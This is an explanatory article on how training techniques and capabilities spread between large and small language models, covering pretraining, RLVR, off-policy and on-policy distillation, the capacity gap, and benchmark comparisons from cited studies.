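# How AI training techniques spread between large and small models, and how to judge forecasts of that spread

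## Model tiers, training stages and the ways a technique can spread

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies usually build these models in several sizes, from large, expensive ones to ones that run on a phone. Abilities that first appear in the biggest models often appear in small ones some months later, and methods tested on small models end up in big ones. Methods also spread between companies. Anyone forecasting AI therefore has to ask how techniques spread, how to test a claim that a particular technique will become dominant, and how accurate earlier claims of that kind have been.

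### Parameters and tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine what text the model produces for a given input, and current models have billions of them. A model with more parameters can generally store more knowledge and handle harder problems, but it is more expensive to run because it needs more memory and more arithmetic for each piece of text.

Google's Gemma 4 family shows the range of model sizes. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes five sizes, from 2.3 billion parameters, not counting some large lookup tables, to 31 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest model needs 4.6 gigabytes of memory and the largest needs 64. Compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely, need 0.8 and 19.2 gigabytes.

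A model's parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to what it costs to run. One Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each piece of text, a design known as a mixture of experts. It needs as much memory as a large model but does roughly as much arithmetic as a small one. Many of the largest open-weight models use this design.

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries. At each step the model assigns a probability to every entry, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers count training text in tokens and charge customers by the million tokens. The unit varies slightly because each developer chooses how to split text. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reported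 that the small model, released in October 2026, used slightly more tokens for the same task because Anthropic had changed how it split text.

### Why one company sells four models

A model tier is a class of models grouped by size and running cost. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current tiers of its Claude family:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Intended use |
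|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Demanding reasoning and very long tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Long coding and office work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | A balance of speed and ability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 | Sorting, extracting and routing text in bulk |

Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for these models, so outsiders have to judge their tier from price and speed. The same is true of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet.

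The top Claude tier costs eighty times as much per token as the bottom tier and is more reliable on harder problems. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises against picking one tier for finance and another for science, because the company trains every tier on the same broad kinds of work. A bank that wants to sort a million emails doesn't need the top tier, while a team that wants a program rewritten overnight may need it. A more capable model often takes fewer steps, so it can cost less per task despite its higher price per token.

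*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from the company Thinking Machines, notes that people can also run small models on their own machines for privacy and update them more easily. Developers use the tiers together too. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page suggests having Fable or Opus plan a job and hand pieces of it to Haiku.

The performance gap between tiers depends heavily on the task. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests operating a computer, Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, where Haiku scored 39.2% and Sonnet 70.6%. A claim that small models have "caught up" therefore means little without a named task.

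### What happens in training

Most companies keep their training recipes at least partly secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, including the data and the intermediate versions of its models, so its Olmo 3 family, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the ingredients of each training stage and the time it took.

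**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computing. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text (web pages, academic papers, code). After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The 32-billion model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens over about 45 days, using 1,024 graphics processors for most of that time. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and some reasoning but tends to continue a question rather than answer it.

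Even here, small models are trained on more tokens per parameter than large ones. The usual rule of thumb for getting the most out of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Recent commercial models use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because extra training makes a small model good enough to replace a larger one that would cost more to run. Olmo 3 shows the same difference between sizes. Its 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, and its 7-billion-parameter model on more than 800.

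**Mid-training** continues the same training task on text chosen to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, selected for mathematics, code and factual questions, with some worked reasoning mixed in to prepare for later stages. Further training on long documents then enabled the model to handle about 65,000 tokens at once. The two steps together took under three days for the 32-billion-parameter model.

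Everything after this is post-training, which usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the researchers used about 2.3 million examples, many with a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. Other companies' models, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated much of that reasoning. In a shorter step called direct preference optimization, the researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

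**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests, rather than on example answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, describes two separate jobs for the hardware: a generator produces the attempts, and a trainer updates the model's parameters from the scores.

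In the common form of the method, the trainer compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. So a problem is useful for RLVR only if the model can sometimes solve it already, which is one reason a method may work at one size and fail at another.

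The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from start to finish. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting the research needed to find the recipe.

### A capability can spread without the technique behind it

A capability spreads when a class of models becomes able to do something it couldn't do before, whereas a technique spreads when developers start using it to train that class. It is often wrong to treat the spread of one as evidence that the other has spread.

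DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes it as the model that put large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre of the recipe. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, DeepSeek then used R1's written reasoning to train much smaller Qwen and Llama models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, Ettinger and colleagues measured 70.3% for the Qwen student with 32 billion parameters and 54.9% for the one with 7 billion. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model got 15.7%. The students learned much of R1's skill without going through its reinforcement learning.

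OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is the opposite case. Its recipe already ended with RLVR. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reproduces that recipe on the 1-billion-parameter version, with two rounds of RLVR on data that include mathematics problems. Yet the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 4.6% on the same contest, while its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6%.

Much changed between the two generations, so those scores don't show which change was responsible. More detailed evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues tested after each stage of post-training. It scored 69.6% on the contest after SFT alone and 71.6% at the end, so it had most of its ability in contest mathematics before reinforcement learning began. RLVR, the last stage, made more difference on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score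 rose from 75.9% to 88.2%. An outsider who knows that a developer uses RLVR therefore still knows rather little about what the resulting model can do.

Outsiders can test how well a closed model performs, but they learn how it was trained only if the company publishes the recipe. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* announced that the small model roughly matched the coding performance of Sonnet 4, a larger model released five months earlier, at a third of the cost. Anyone with an account can check that claim.

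Even a published comparison can mix several causes. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored 37.5% on the 2026 AIME, while Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model with roughly ten times as many parameters, scored 20.8%. But Google also added a mode in Gemma 4 that lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. And on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 3 27B is still ahead, 67.6% to 60.0%.

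### Three directions of spread

The plainest example of spread **from large models to small ones** is R1 and the smaller models distilled from it. Google did something similar within one company, relying on distillation from a large teacher in its post-training for Gemma 3. Distillation mostly transfers capability, so the small model gains some of the large one's skill, whatever method produced that skill.

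**From small experiments to large models.** Here the technique itself moves. Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. They tested choices about pretraining data on models of 1 billion parameters or fewer, because testing every idea at full size would take too much compute.

Such small models often do no better than chance on tests of mathematics and code, so a real improvement in the data may not raise their scores. The researchers therefore measured the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model can produce that answer. But no proxy can establish in advance whether a method that beats the alternatives at 1 billion parameters will still do so at 32 billion.

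**From one company to another.** Companies pick up techniques from each other's reports and downloadable models. The Allen Institute coined the name RLVR in November 2024, in its report on the model Tülu 3. DeepSeek's R1, released two months later, used the approach on a far larger scale. The Allen Institute later built Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek, and added refinements from other groups.

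The most discussed case of 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). A developer trains several specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and code, then uses them to score each token of the text that a single student model generates. Lambert and Timbers trace it from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026 to DeepSeek V4 in April and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. They also list recent models trained without it, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

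NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family shows how easily one direction of spread can be mistaken for another. Ultra is the largest model in the family and Nano is the smallest. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Technical Report* describes training Nano with SFT, RLVR and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. NVIDIA released Nano in December 2025, a month before the date that Lambert and Timbers give for the first MOPD recipe. Timing therefore explains the absence of MOPD at least as well as size does, so its absence doesn't show that the method is reserved for large models.

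## Training small models on text written by large ones

The simplest way to move an ability from a large model to a small one is to have the large model write a great many answers and train the small one to reproduce them. This is off-policy distillation. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that produces the text, and here the student isn't the one producing it.) A typical run has four steps:

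1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks.
2. The teacher writes one or more answers to each prompt, usually with its reasoning.
3. A program, or another model, removes answers that are wrong or unreadable.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the rest, as in ordinary SFT.

The first three steps need doing only once. Anyone who has the resulting file can then use it to train any number of students of any size.

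### Soft labels and hard labels

Distillation is older than large language models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large, slow networks for recognising images and speech into small, fast ones. They noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers also contain information. A good network very rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. So they trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities for every possible answer. These probabilities are called soft labels, to distinguish them from hard labels, which give only a single answer.

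A network computes a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so that small ones have more influence on training. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T, training reduces this loss:

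loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q of the correct answer, at T = 1)

The first part rewards the student for matching the teacher, and the second is ordinary training on the right answer. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight w on the second part. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the first part's effect on the student by roughly that factor.

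In a language model the possible answers are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the calculation repeats at every position in the text. The hard-label form is much simpler, because it uses only the token that the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −log q of the teacher's token

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The teacher writes "cup". The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's probability, which is how strongly, and in which direction, each kind of label moves the student's scores at temperature 1.

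| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Effect of the hard label "cup" | Effect of soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.700 | 0.70 | +0.300 | 0 |
| mug | 0.250 | 0.10 | −0.100 | +0.150 |
| bowl | 0.049 | 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.051 |
| carrot | 0.001 | 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.099 |

The hard label lowers "mug" exactly as much as "carrot", while the soft labels raise "mug", lower "carrot" and leave "cup" unchanged because the student's probability for "cup" already matches the teacher's. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's four probabilities would become 0.53, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.02.

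Hard labels can eventually teach the same thing. If the teacher finished this sentence a thousand times, about 250 would end in "mug". But a long passage almost never occurs twice in a training set, so the student usually gets one draw from the teacher's probabilities instead of the whole list.

In one experiment on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training on soft labels. The large network made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they made one correction for its bias against 3s, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

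Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities, which in practice come from having its parameters or from a provider that shares more of them than most do. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or some way of matching their vocabularies. Hard labels require only the teacher's text, which anyone with an account can collect from a closed model, although the provider may forbid it.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

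DeepSeek used hard labels for its January 2025 release, which brought long written reasoning to small models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples. About 600,000 contain reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the correct ones, and dropped any that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens.

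DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models on this set, going through it two or three times, without reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on a mathematics contest, graduate-level science questions and a programming test. It includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
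| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics by a wide margin. But it was far behind on the other two tests, and its 33.8% on GPQA isn't much better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics, so training on R1's text doesn't account for all of their mathematical ability. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, but distillation produced better results.

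Other groups soon improved on these students using the same method. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the questions and answers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, against 42.9% for R1's 7-billion-parameter student. By the end of 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had also outscored that student on the 2024 AIME, even before its reinforcement learning. Researchers now use the R1 students mostly as baselines, and newer small reasoning models usually add reinforcement learning after distillation.

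### Why copying ChatGPT had failed

Two years earlier, training on a stronger model's answers had looked like a dead end. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on text from ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

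Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, these models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the factual errors.

The same paper reports an exception that helps to explain R1. Broad imitation of ChatGPT didn't work, but training a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia greatly improved its score on a test of that kind of question. DeepSeek's data were also narrow, since three-quarters of the samples were mathematics or code, and most of the tests covered the same subjects.

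DeepSeek also used nearly 30 times as many tokens, and its students started from much better base models. Gudibande and colleagues had found that a better base model helped far more than extra imitation data. R1's text also included long worked solutions, which give a small model a procedure it can use on other problems. A short answer from ChatGPT gives it only a conclusion, often one that depends on facts the small model never learned.

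DeepSeek's removal of wrong answers probably mattered less than one would expect. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers, and none did significantly better than keeping every answer.

These all changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 2023 paper concluded that broad imitation would need either an enormous dataset or better base models. DeepSeek had far more data and better base models, and aimed at a narrower target. Its results are therefore more consistent with the paper's argument than with the paper's title.

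### Errors that build up

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue good text, but in use it has to continue its own output. An early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

The longer a student model reasons, the more chances it has to make a mistake it can't recover from. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the student permanently off course. Over 5,355 tokens, the average length of a sample in DeepSeek's set, roughly 59% of answers would stay on course. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, only about 0.5% would. Real models do better because they can recover, and R1's reasoning includes passages in which the model checks and corrects itself.

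The French developer Mistral saw something similar among the reasoning models in its report *Ministral 3* (2026), which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Plain SFT on reasoning text left the smallest model wordy and prone to endless repetition. Training it on soft labels from a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, reduced the problem and made later reinforcement learning more stable. A model that has drifted away from its training text would be expected to repeat itself in this way, but Mistral did not test that explanation. On-policy distillation addresses such drift more directly by training the student on text it generates itself.

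### The capacity gap

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out a formula for it. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, using soft labels throughout. Their measure was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the token that really comes next. The formula predicts the student's loss:

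Lₛ = Lₜ + M × (A ÷ Nₛ^α + B ÷ Dₛ^β)^γ

M = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

- Lₛ and Lₜ are the losses of the student and the teacher.
- Nₛ is the student's parameter count, and Dₛ is the number of tokens in its training.
- L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of data.
- The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

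The first term, Lₜ, is the loss of a student that copies its teacher perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from copying imperfectly, and it shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data. Improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the second by increasing M, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to match. Beyond a certain point, the second term rises faster than the first falls, and the student gets worse.

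That point depends on the ratio of Lₜ to L₀, which compares how well the teacher and the student learn. Size alone doesn't determine it, because a small teacher trained for a very long time can be too good for its student. Two teachers of different sizes with the same loss should produce equally good students. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher either already exists or has other uses. With enough data, ordinary training always catches up. A developer already selling a flagship model meets the second condition, so distilling a whole family of smaller models makes economic sense. A group that wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to train the small model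 directly.

These results concern loss on web text, and test scores can follow a different pattern. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers and measured its average accuracy on 15 tests. Among the teachers trained longest, the one the same size as the student raised accuracy by 4.3% over ordinary training, the one with 3.8 billion parameters by 3.5%, and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. Even a teacher smaller than the student and trained on less text raised accuracy by 1.3%.

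Those are percentages of a score of about 40%, so the gap between the best and worst of the three long-trained teachers is only around 0.6 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter teacher with a tenth of the training also gave 4.3%. The experiment is good evidence that a weak teacher can help and that a stronger one can stop helping, but weaker evidence for any particular ranking of teachers.

### Ministral and other small models

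Mistral used distillation from the start to build its three Ministral sizes. It began with Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and removed the layers and connections that contributed least until 14 billion parameters were left. It then trained the reduced model on soft labels from the original. It cut that model to 8 billion parameters and then to 3 billion, training after each cut with the original model as the teacher.

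This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of training. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models used 36 trillion. The results, before any post-training, were uneven:

| Test | Original, 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 81.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 79.3% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

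The smallest model scored a quarter lower than the original on recalling facts. Storing facts takes parameters, and the small models had fewer of them. Yet the smallest model beat the original at mathematics. A student can't normally copy a skill its teacher lacks, so the extra mathematical ability probably came from the training text rather than from the teacher's probabilities.

Other developers besides Mistral have distilled models during pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues say this produced better models than ordinary pretraining in Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's AFM families, though they also cite one group that found the opposite.

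Developers disagree about details, such as whether to mix soft labels with ordinary next-token training. *Ministral 3* reports that soft labels alone worked best, while Lu and Liu generally found a mixture better. This may be partly because Lu and Liu included many weak teachers, whose mistakes can be corrected by training on real text.

### The best teacher is often not the strongest

The capacity gap also seems to appear when small models learn from written reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students often did worse after training on long reasoning, or on reasoning from a large teacher, than after training on simpler text. The problem was worse for base models than for models that could already follow instructions, and milder for models specialised in mathematics. The paper suggests that small models lack some of the background knowledge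 needed to follow long solutions.

That can't be a complete explanation, because some strong models are poor teachers even for larger students. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, by training a 7-billion-parameter student on each model's answers to the same questions. R1 scored higher than QwQ on most of the tests they used, by 23 points on one set of science and mathematics problems. Yet the student's average score was 1.9 points higher when QwQ rather than R1 answered the coding questions, and 2.6 points higher when QwQ answered the mathematics questions.

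The broadest test so far is *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026). Yang, Lai and colleagues had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's answers, repeating everything three times. This table gives the average scores on four mathematics tests for eight of the teachers and three of the students, all Qwen base models.

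| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 3-billion student | 7-billion student | 14-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
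| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

R1 fits the idea of a capacity gap quite well. It was nearly the best teacher for the 14-billion-parameter student but well behind the best for the smallest student. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, doesn't fit, because it was a poor teacher for students of every size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher beat the 235-billion-parameter one for all five students, so a mismatch between model families can't explain all the results either.

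Yang and colleagues propose that the best training text is unfamiliar to the student, but not so unfamiliar that the student can't learn from it. A token's surprisal is −log of the probability the student assigns it, and its rank is its position when the possible next tokens are ordered from most to least likely. They score a text by dividing the sum of its tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals, and a lower score is better.

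A token with a probability of 0.70 and rank 1 gives 1 ÷ 0.36, or 2.8, and the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.001 and rank 300 gives about 43, and is too strange for the student to learn from easily. A token with a probability of 0.10 and rank 2 gives 0.87. The student wouldn't usually write this token, but ranks it near the top.

For each student, the researchers ranked the teachers by this measure and by the results of training. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical order. Using the measure to choose teachers and individual solutions also produced better students than earlier selection methods did. The measure is therefore a useful predictor, at least in mathematics, but only a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why the larger Qwen model writes text that is harder to learn from.

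Other work suggests some reasons. One may be the length of the teacher's solutions, though longer solutions can either help or hurt the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to write shorter solutions. That teacher's student scored 56.88 and the other student scored 58.96, perhaps because the short solutions left out steps that a smaller model needs. The method adds the teacher's token-by-token preferences to reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to plain SFT. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher that is better overall can still suggest a worse next step than the student would have taken.

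The best teacher also depends on the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under 1 billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, itself one of the R1 students, was the best teacher for summaries, but a data pipeline built on a 120-billion-parameter model was better for classification.

*Ministral 3* partly contradicts these findings. It confirms the capacity gap in pretraining but reports that students kept benefiting from stronger teachers in post-training. Mistral therefore switched to a larger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, for SFT. It trained its students on that teacher's probabilities (soft labels), while Guha and Yang trained theirs only on text. Soft labels may make a strong teacher easier to follow, but none of these studies compared soft labels with text across the same set of teachers.

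For now, developers find good teachers by trial and error. In a 2026 post on the Substack newsletter natolambert, Nathan Lambert wrote that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". Lambert still sees a clear use for frontier teachers in fields new to the model being trained, such as research-level physics, where the developer needs some good solutions to start from. But SFT on a teacher's text is now the start of a long process, and Lambert expects its share of final performance to keep falling as developers do more reinforcement learning.

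## Letting the small model write and the large model grade

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. Lu compares training on a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In the same analogy, reinforcement learning is like playing alone and finding out only who won, while on-policy distillation is like having a coach mark each of the beginner's moves.

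The idea is older than today's language models. As Lu notes, a 2010 algorithm called DAgger used an expert's judgements of situations the learner had reached, and in 2023 two research groups adapted the approach to language models. It attracted far more attention after Alibaba's Qwen team reported in May 2025 that the method had beaten reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute.

### The algorithm and its formula

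Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the student's token.
3. The training program scores each token by comparing the teacher's probability with the student's.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to make high-scoring tokens more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated student then writes new answers.

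The teacher can grade a whole answer in a single pass, which takes much less compute than writing one. The method needs no answer key, so it works on prompts whose answers no program can check. But, like training on soft labels, it needs the teacher's probabilities.

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over many prompts and many of the student's answers:

loss = Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) = Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log(qₜ(v) ÷ pₜ(v))

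- t is a position in the student's answer.
- v is a token in the vocabulary.
- qₜ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position t, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far.
- pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token after the same text.
- log is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats.

This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL swaps the two models, giving KL(p ‖ q).

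Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The reverse KL is then:

0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.659 − 0.254 + 0 = 0.405 nats

The Apple study *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly this loss pushes the student towards or away from each token. The push is q × (log(p ÷ q) + KL), whereas for forward KL it is p − q.

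| Token | Student | Teacher | Score, log(p ÷ q) | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.416 | −0.400 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 | +0.376 | +0.400 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.040 | 0 |

Both losses lower A and raise B. Reverse KL also raises C slightly, although the two models already give it the same probability, because C's score of zero is higher than the student's average score of −0.405.

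The two losses differ more when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.495 to each of two tokens that start good methods, and 0.01 to a third token that doesn't lead to a solution. One student nearly always uses the first method, while another gives all three tokens equal probability.

| Student's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
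| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Forward KL, which training on soft labels minimises, favours a student that covers everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL favours a student that uses only one method but almost never writes nonsense, which is usually the better compromise for a small model.

Most implementations score only the token that the student wrote, instead of summing over the whole vocabulary. Over many answers, these scores average out to the same loss. Li, Zuo and colleagues found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) that scoring only the written token did about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens at each position. Comparing only the single most probable token was clearly worse, because a small change in the student can alter which token that is.

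### Why a grade on every token teaches faster

In Lu's example, a 4-billion-parameter student was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The right answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier reasoning. Ordinary RLVR would have given every token of that attempt the same bad score.

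A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is, while token-by-token grades carry more as the attempt gets longer. The advantage is smaller than the number of tokens suggests, because the small and large models agree on most tokens.

Lu measured the advantage by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then using the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher's score on the 2024 AIME in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

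The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation could have replaced that training. Lu thinks reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, while distillation copies only the one the search eventually found.

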